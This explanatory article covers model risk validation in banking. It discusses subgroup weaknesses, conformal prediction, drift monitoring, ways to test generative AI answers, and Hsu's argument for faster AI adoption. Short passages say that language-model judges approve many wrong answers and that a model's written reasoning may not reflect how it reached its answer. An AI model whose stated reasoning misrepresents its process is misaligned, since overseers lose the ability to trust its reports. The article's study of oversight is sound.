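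A medical study suggests that ranking segments by weakness can be unreliable. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) ranks subgroups by how far models might disagree about them, but the ranking had a correlation of only 0.032 with the gaps in AUC between models on separate data. Comparing five models instead of one pair also raised the number of subgroups over the study's clinical threshold from 9 out of 158 to 67. Some of the extra cases may be real, but more comparisons also make chance findings more likely.

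A validator can guard against this by searching one part of the data and checking the worst slices on another part. The segment in the example would almost certainly still have a high error rate in the second part, because it contains 150 errors, while the average error rate would produce 25, give or take about five.

### Choosing a response

Once the validator has confirmed the weak segment, the bank could retrain the model, stop using it for the loans in that segment or have staff review its decisions on them. The table below uses assumed results. Retraining halves the segment's errors but raises the error rate elsewhere by half a percentage point. Staff correct 90 of the 150 errors but wrongly overturn 35 of the 350 correct decisions.

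| Response | Errors in the segment | Errors elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Retrain | 75 | 398 | 473 |
| Restrict use | None from the model | 350 | 350 |
| Manual review | 95 | 350 | 445 |

Restricting use looks best only because it leaves 500 loans out of the count. The bank still has to decide on them some other way, and if it declines them all, it will turn away many people who would have repaid. Retraining helps surprisingly little, and the benefit would disappear if the error rate elsewhere rose by 0.8 points instead of 0.5. Modeva, PiML's successor, can compare two models' accuracy slice by slice, which would show this trade-off. Sudjianto and Zhang also suggest building a separate model for a weak segment, but 500 loans may be too few to train one well.

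Manual review could start immediately and would take 250 hours at half an hour per loan. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which kind of error the model mostly makes. In the earlier lending example, a $10,000 loan that defaults costs the bank $6,000, while wrongly rejecting a good borrower costs it about $150 in lost income, though the borrower may lose much more. If most of the 150 errors are bad loans that the model approved, the review is clearly worth the staff time. The bank can then retrain the model without rushing and stop the reviews if the new version works.

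This also partly answers the objection that validation delays useful models. The Federal Reserve accepts that an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation is complete, if the bank pays attention to the model's limitations and applies controls such as restricted use or closer monitoring. A temporary exception can become permanent, so the bank should give it an end date.

### Uncertainty, noise and changed conditions

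In Sudjianto and Zhang's procedure, reliability is how much a bank can trust an individual output. They recommend split conformal prediction, which puts a range around each estimate. Developers train the model on one part of the data and measure its errors on another. With a 90% target, if 90% of those errors are below $2,000, the range for a new case is the prediction plus or minus $2,000. The validator then measures the range's width and its coverage, which is how often the true value falls inside it. The model fails if coverage is well below the target or the ranges are too wide to guide a decision. On PiML's *Reliability* page, a bike-rental model with a 90% target has coverage of 90.14%.

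Good overall coverage, like good overall accuracy, can hide a weak segment. If ranges cover 92% of 9,500 loans but only 52% of another 500, they cover 90% overall, so validators should calculate coverage for each important segment. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, they can compare predicted probabilities with actual rates. The earlier credit score that predicted 2% defaults when the true rate was 4% would fail this check.

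Robustness is how well a model performs when its inputs contain small errors. To test it, the validator adds random noise to the inputs, measures how much performance falls, and repeats with more noise. A model fails if its performance drops sharply, or if a trivial change in income reverses a loan decision. Sudjianto and Zhang link this failure to "benign overfitting", a term statisticians normally use for models that fit noise in their training data but still predict new data well. Such a model could pass an ordinary test but do badly when its inputs contain errors.

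For a categorical input, the noise level set in PiML is higher than the share of values that actually change. PiML's *Robustness* page gives the example of an input with categories A, B and C, which make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the data. With the noise level at 0.3, the software redraws 30% of the values in those proportions. But 34% of the redrawn values will be the same as before, so only about 20% of the data changes. A validator who reports that the model was robust to 30% noise would be overstating the result.

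Resilience concerns larger changes, such as a recession or a new type of customer. PiML simulates four kinds of changed data and measures the fall in performance. One of them, according to PiML's *Resilience* page, selects the test cases with the largest errors. Validators can then look for the inputs that distinguish these cases from the others. If the worst cases mostly involve small deposits and the bank plans to make more such loans, average performance is likely to fall even if nothing else changes. This test can only use cases the bank already has, so it can't show how borrowers would behave in conditions none of them has experienced.

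### Monitoring after launch

Sudjianto and Zhang give two reasons a working model may deteriorate. In data drift, the inputs change, for example because more low-income people apply. In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and outcome changes, so that people with the same income and debts default more often than before.

To tell them apart, they match each new borrower with similar borrowers from the development data and compare the model's errors on the two groups. If the errors are similar, the model still works for that kind of borrower, and a change in the mix of applicants probably explains the decline. If the errors differ, the relationship between the inputs and default has probably changed. The method is sensible, but it needs outcomes, and a loan made today may not default for a year or more. Until then, the bank can do little more than monitor the model's inputs.

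The paper's measures for watching inputs contain an error that could matter in practice. It treats the Population Stability Index (PSI), which many banks use, as another name for Jensen–Shannon divergence, but they are different measures. If the share of low-income borrowers rises from 20% to 40%, then

PSI = (0.4 − 0.2) × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.2) + (0.6 − 0.8) × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 0.20.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence for the same change is about 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1. A common first alarm level for PSI is 0.1. A bank that also used 0.1 for the Jensen–Shannon divergence would miss a doubling in its share of low-income borrowers.

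Sudjianto and Zhang recommend reviewing a model regularly, for example every quarter or year, and after events such as a change in interest rates. Sudjianto told GDS Link he had learned from living through the 2008 crisis and Covid that models tend to work in good times and fail when banks most need them. He therefore wants banks to decide in advance what they will do when a model fails.

### Mistakes Sudjianto sees in practice

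Besides judging models on performance alone, Sudjianto criticises some more specific habits, most of them in the GDS Link interview.

- Letting a lending model learn continuously. He called the idea "completely bonkers" in the same interview, because a bank that approves a loan may still hold it in the next recession. By contrast, he would happily retrain a video recommender every 15 minutes. His argument shows why a lending model should be resilient, but it is weaker as a case against updates, since the bank keeps making new loans and could use a better model for those. In fact, his paper with Zhang lists continuous learning as one way to maintain a model, with a warning about fitting short-term noise.
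- Relying on back-tests to predict unfamiliar conditions. He told GDS Link that models had never seen anything like the jump in unemployment during Covid. For stress tests, he recommends running challenger models built with other methods, because they will be wrong in different ways. They may still share a blind spot if they all learn from the same history.
- Accepting one fairness result for the whole portfolio. A model can look fair overall and be less fair in one pocket, he said in that interview, and new applicants may shift towards that pocket. He wants banks to keep testing fairness after launch, in collections and marketing as well as in lending decisions.
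- Making excuses for opaque models. He told GDS Link that the problem of interpretability is solved for tabular data, which overlooks the trouble that correlated inputs cause.
- Putting the head of responsible AI under the business that builds and uses the models. In *Fireside Chat*, he treated this as a conflict of interest and also questioned how senior such people are. A separate reporting line doesn't guarantee good reviews, but a bank can check for one far more easily than it can check a reviewer's competence.

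## Judging generative AI for use in a bank

A credit score is a single number that a validator can later check against whether the applicant repaid or defaulted. When a chatbot answers a question about mortgage fees, many different paragraphs would be acceptable, and a fluent one could still state the wrong fee. In his interview with Evalueserve, Sudjianto discusses this difference between predictive and generative AI. He wants banks to adapt their model risk practices to it, including how they deal with a model's limitations and train its users.

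Training matters more with generative AI than with a credit score because the user helps to produce the output. A loan officer can change a chatbot's answer by rewording the question, but can't change how a credit score works. The officer also has to decide whether to believe the answer, and is more likely to check a figure if they know that language models can produce false figures.

Sudjianto also sees a shift towards specialised models, which companies tailor to their own data. A validator can test a model more easily when its job is narrow. If a model only answers questions about mortgage terms, the bank can list the relevant documents and check that its tests cover them.

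Sudjianto is sceptical of vendors' claims but doesn't oppose banks using generative AI. His firm, KnowlytiX, says on Leanpub that it aims to make AI agents trustworthy enough for regulated industries to put into production. The firm gains when banks adopt agents and also when they worry about them. In *Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services*, Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues (2026) expect banks to use more agents but warn that a language model checking another can miss errors that are fluently worded, so exact quantities need exact checks.

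### The 2024 method for testing answers

While at H2O.ai, Sudjianto worked on a way to test language models without using another one as the judge. In *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (2024), Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues argue that a model acting as judge may share the misconceptions of the model it grades, and that nobody can explain its verdicts. They focus on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the bank's documents for relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. The documents limit what the answer should contain, which makes testing easier.

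The first step is to generate test questions. Software turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and uses the embeddings to group the passages by topic. Testers sample passages from every topic, so that a rare subject such as a dead customer's account gets questions even if most of the documents are about credit cards. A language model writes the questions, which range from simple factual ones to ones that require several documents to answer.

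Questions written this way tend to borrow the documents' vocabulary, which real customers may not know. The method partly makes up for this with separate tests that use spelling mistakes, colloquial wording, misleading information and subjects the documents don't cover.

The next task is to score the answers. To measure groundedness, or how well the source supports an answer, the software finds the most similar source sentence for each sentence of the answer and averages the results:

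groundedness = (1/k) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, cⱼ)

Here k is the number of sentences in the answer, aᵢ and cⱼ are the embeddings of an answer sentence and a source sentence, and cos is their similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose four sentences score 0.95 and a fifth, which the model invented, scores 0.30. The average is still 0.82, so the paper also recommends looking at the lowest-scoring sentence. Similar calculations measure how well the retrieved passages fit the question and how well the answer addresses it.

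Similarity is a poor guide to exact figures. "The fee is $25" and "the fee is $35" have the same topic and almost the same words, so their embeddings will probably be close. The method's other measure, entailment, should do better in principle, because it uses a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. But the entailment model and the model that produces the embeddings are both neural networks that a validator can't interpret. Sudjianto's objection to opaque judges therefore still applies to the numbers that go into the scoring formulas, even though the formulas themselves are transparent.

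One of the formulas also has a flaw. To check whether an answer covers everything in the source, the paper uses Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of sentences into the other. Its suggested shortcut, averaging the distance between every source sentence and every answer sentence, can give a complete answer and half of one the same score. Suppose a source has two unrelated sentences a distance of 1 apart. An answer that repeats both sentences scores (0 + 1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.5, and an answer that repeats only one scores (0 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5. The true Wasserstein distances are 0 and 0.5.

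### Calibrating the scores to human ratings

A groundedness score of 0.82 means little until someone compares it with human judgement. In the 2024 method, people label a sample of answers as grounded or not, and a logistic regression converts each raw score into the probability that a person would call the answer grounded.

Conformal prediction, which put ranges around numerical estimates in the previous section, then uses a second labelled sample to decide which verdicts the software can give without human review. Suppose the target is 90%, and the regression gave the person's verdict a probability of at least 0.3 in 90% of the labelled cases. The software then keeps every verdict with a probability of at least 0.3. If an answer has a 0.9 probability of being grounded, the software keeps only "grounded". If the probability is 0.5, it keeps both verdicts, and a person should review the answer.

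Software that meets the 90% target can still be wrong on more than 10% of the verdicts the bank would accept without review. If it keeps both verdicts as possible for 400 of 1,000 answers, it can't be wrong about those 400, so all 100 errors that the target allows can fall among the other 600, or one in six. Validators should measure that error rate separately. The target also holds only if new questions resemble the labelled ones, and Sudjianto and his colleagues acknowledge that a small or uniform sample of ratings may not be representative.

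The final step is to find weak topics by comparing scores across subjects and types of question, first separately and then in pairs, much as PiML slices the data for a credit model. A chatbot might handle simple questions about overdrafts well but fail when the answer requires two documents. The paper illustrates these steps with sample charts but doesn't report how often the scores matched human ratings.

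Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) later compared similar measures with language-model judges in *FinReflectKG*. They used 755 question-answer pairs drawn from the annual reports of 57 large US companies. Human reviewers had labelled 513 of the answers as grounded and 242 as not. The researchers first gave the measures and judges only the report's text, then added facts that a language model had extracted from it, some of them wrong.

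| Checker | F1, text only | MCC, text only | MCC, with extracted facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen as judge | 0.863 | 0.505 | 0.205 |
| GPT-OSS as judge | 0.849 | 0.493 | 0.159 |
| Similarity (Qwen embeddings) | 0.824 | 0.317 | 0.288 |
| Entailment model | 0.809 | 0.177 | 0.117 |

F1 combines the share of approvals that were correct with the share of good answers that were approved. It makes the checkers look better than they are here, because approving all 755 answers would have scored 0.81. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more informative, since 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect.

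On text alone, the language-model judges Sudjianto distrusts beat both of the measures he prefers. Calibration wouldn't have closed the gap, because it changes the probability attached to each score but keeps the answers in the same order. With the faulty extracted facts added, however, similarity did better than either judge. The comparison isn't a full test of his method, which combines several measures and sends doubtful cases to people, but it suggests that a bank should compare a language-model judge with similarity scores on its own documents before replacing the judge.

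### FinStructBench and its answer key

Sudjianto's more recent work deals with exact figures, where similarity is weakest. Sudjianto and Lau's *FinStructBench* first turns a financial document into a knowledge graph, which stores facts as linked entries, such as a model's name, a performance measure and its value. Software generates questions from the graph and calculates the answers from the same entries, so nobody has to write an answer key.

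The ten categories of question are exact recall, checking a value against a threshold, cross-reference, counting, detecting contradictions, reasoning through several linked facts, noticing that something is absent, ranking, calculation and combining figures across tables. Counting the models that breached a limit, for example, requires finding every one. KnowlytiX supplies five synthetic reports for the test, on model validation, fair lending, stress testing, a credit portfolio and bank capital.

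On 454 questions, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 58% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65%. The graph scored 100%, but only because it also supplied the answer key. Opus did 20 percentage points better than Sonnet on calculation and 18 points better on cross-reference, but no better on questions that required a complete list or several tables. Sudjianto and Lau conclude that larger models don't fix these failures. Two models from one company, tested on an average of about 45 questions per category, are limited evidence for that conclusion. A bank would also have good reason to let a model write and run a short program, which could count the rows of a table exactly.

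The answers are correct relative to the graph, so errors in building the graph carry over into the answers. If the software reads a figure from the 2023 column as 2024, the wrong figure goes into the answer key. The graph still scores 100%, and a model that reads the document correctly is marked wrong on that question.

Questions that draw on many facts are the most likely to rely on a wrong entry. If 2% of entries are wrong, independently of each other, a question that uses one entry has a 2% chance of relying on an error, and a question that uses ten has a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Not every such error would change the answer, but some of the apparent weakness of models at counting and combining figures could be due to errors in the answer key.

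Sudjianto and Lau compared ways of building the graph. Claude Opus 4 on its own recovered only 12.5% of the structured data. When they ran fixed text-matching rules first and then a language model, the model kept everything the rules had found and added 22% more entries from the prose. This doesn't show that the rules had read the data correctly. About 18% of the entries in the combined graph (22 out of 122) came from a language model, so an answer key built this way isn't fully independent of the technology it tests.

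Kumar and colleagues show that bad entries can make a judge's verdicts worse. When they added extracted facts, the Qwen judge's verdict changed on 113 answers, 20 for the better and 93 for the worse. The most common fault was a fact attached to the wrong period. They left such errors in deliberately. Sudjianto's rules should make fewer errors on tidy synthetic reports, but real bank reports, with merged cells and footnotes, are harder to read.

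The remedy is to test the graph first. *Auditable Financial Knowledge Graphs* (2026) proposes grading a graph on seven weighted dimensions and requiring it to pass two other checks. A validator with less time could compare 300 randomly chosen entries with the original documents. If there were no errors, the validator could be 95% confident that the graph's error rate is below about 1%.

By default, KnowlytiX's software scores a financial value as close enough if it is within 1% of the right one. A capital ratio of 10.4% is within 1% of 10.5%, but it would put a bank with a 10.5% minimum in breach. Validators should set a tighter tolerance for any figure they will compare with a limit.

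### Using one language model to check another

In *When the Judge is Wrong*, Sudjianto and Lau used the same 454 questions to measure how often Claude Opus 4.6, as a judge, approves a wrong answer. The rate depended heavily on the information and instructions it had.

| What the judge had | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|
| The correct answer, with strict instructions | 7.1% |
| The correct answer, with lenient instructions | 12.0% |
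| The full source document | 31.7% |
| Neither | 40.4% |

A bank checking live answers would usually be in the third position, with the document but no answer key. There the judge approved 75% of wrong answers about thresholds and 39% of wrong calculations. These figures cover only one model, come from people whose company sells an alternative, and would be affected by any faults in the graph. But other papers support the principle. *VeriFin* (2026) warns that a language-model judge may approve a claim that doesn't follow from a company's filing, and presents a checker that withholds approval when it can't establish support for a number. *Beyond LLM Wrappers* (2026) recommends checking claims against source records.

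Kumar and colleagues' results are a reason to keep the judge as well. It would be sensible to use ordinary code to look up and recalculate every figure, and a language model to flag problems that code can't detect, such as an answer that leaves out an important condition.

### How much of the caution survives better models

Anthropic has since released stronger models than the ones Sudjianto and Lau tested, so the 58% and 65% scores don't show what language models can do now. Even a much higher score wouldn't show that a model is reliable, because it can do well on a single try and still be inconsistent across repeated tries.

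A model with a 97% chance of being right on each of five independent tries would get all five right only 86% of the time. That stricter measure is often the relevant one for a bank, because two customers who ask about the same fee in different words should get the same answer, and an agent that needs five correct steps in a row fails if any of them is wrong.

Some of Sudjianto's points depend on models being weak. His evidence that models can't compile complete lists or extract tables on their own may already be out of date. The case for specialised models is also weaker if a general model does the job equally well, although a bank may still want a specialised one for cost, privacy or control.

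Relying on a language model as a judge becomes less risky as models improve, but some risk remains. If a chatbot gets 35% of 1,000 answers wrong and the judge approves 31.7% of those, it approves 111 wrong answers. If the chatbot gets only 2% wrong, the judge approves about six at the same approval rate. But the remaining errors may be harder to spot, and if the chatbot answered a million questions, the judge would still approve more than 6,000 wrong answers.

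His advice on exact checks, weak topics and user training applies even if the model makes few errors. A bank needs the right capital ratio however good the model is, and a model with a low average error rate can still often be wrong on a particular subject. Training may even matter more when errors are rare, because people who have seen a hundred correct answers are less likely to check the next one.

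### The case for adopting AI faster

Michael Hsu, who led the OCC as Acting Comptroller from 2021 to early 2025, believes banks now risk more by moving too slowly than too fast. In a podcast interview transcribed in StationLM's *Banks Can't Wait on AI, Former OCC Chief Hsu Says* (2026), he compares waiting to keeping old computer systems until they become dangerous. He argues that each thing an organisation learns to do with AI makes the next one easier, so latecomers fall further behind. He wants managers to use the tools themselves, because studying them or hiring consultants is no substitute. He also cautions banks against rushing.

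Hsu also doubts that model risk management is the right starting point. He describes it as a gate that works well for single-purpose calculators, but people can ask a language model for almost anything. He spoke to three banks that were using nearly the same AI product. One treated it as a model, another as software and the third as a vendor purchase, and each approach would miss some of the risks. He would rather banks started with what the product is, what they want it to do and what could go wrong. Sudjianto and his colleagues begin their 2024 method in a similar way.

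They disagree more clearly about who should do the checking. Hsu thinks asking people to approve every step soon leads them to click "yes" without reading. He cites a software company where AI agents write all the code and other agents check it continuously. He believes this can be stronger than human review if a company does it well and pays for the computing. Sudjianto's evidence suggests caution about copying this for financial documents. Agents can check code by running tests that either pass or fail, but a credit memo has no such test unless the bank builds one.

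An example with assumed figures shows how both men could be right. An assistant answers 1,000 staff questions a day and saves three minutes for each of its 970 correct answers, or 48.5 hours. Its 30 wrong answers take two hours each to fix, so the bank loses 11.5 hours a day. If an exact check stops 20 of the wrong answers but also 50 correct ones, and staff look those answers up in the usual way, the saving falls to 46 hours and the time spent fixing errors to 20. The bank then saves 26 hours a day compared with having no assistant. Launching without the check would be a mistake, but delaying the launch for another 60 working days once the check works would waste 1,560 hours.

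### Whether banks need to understand the model

Hsu also argues that regulators should care less about interpreting generative AI and more about whether a bank can fix it. He makes this argument in a Risk.net comment, *When AI models malfunction, address the problem not the math*, and at greater length in an article for the newsletter Open Banker. He reasons that interpretability is useful in an ordinary risk model because it shows which part to repair. In *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI*, Hsu points out that nobody can yet repair a language model that way.

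He proposes recording enough of what the system does to find and correct the step that failed. In a money-laundering investigation, for example, a bank could replace the question "is this transaction suspicious?" with ten smaller prompts for tasks such as summarising the transaction, checking it against a list of warning signs and looking for missing customer information. Reviewers can check each result and rewrite the prompt that caused an error. Hsu admits that long chains of prompts can be brittle and open to malicious instructions, and that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

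Sudjianto's 2024 method tests only what goes into and comes out of the system, which is less opposed to his approach to interpretability than it sounds. He told WatersTechnology that interpretability for complex language models can come from "understanding how the corpus of queries and answers are embedded", which means mapping what people ask and how the system responds, without tracing the model's internal calculations. The method helps a bank decide which topics need better documents or a human reviewer.

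Hsu's standard is too low for some decisions. *Managing explanations* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, treats explainability as essential for accountability, compliance and consumer trust as well. A US lender that rejects an applicant has to give the main reasons, and a record that helps an engineer correct later decisions may not contain those reasons. For such decisions, the bank can use an inherently interpretable credit model to decide and use the language model only to gather documents or draft the letter.

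In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) suggest judging interpretability research by what it allows people to do. A validator can judge any explanation a vendor offers for a language model the same way. If the explanation wouldn't help anyone correct an error, restrict a use or answer a customer's complaint, the bank shouldn't count it as evidence that the model is safe to use.
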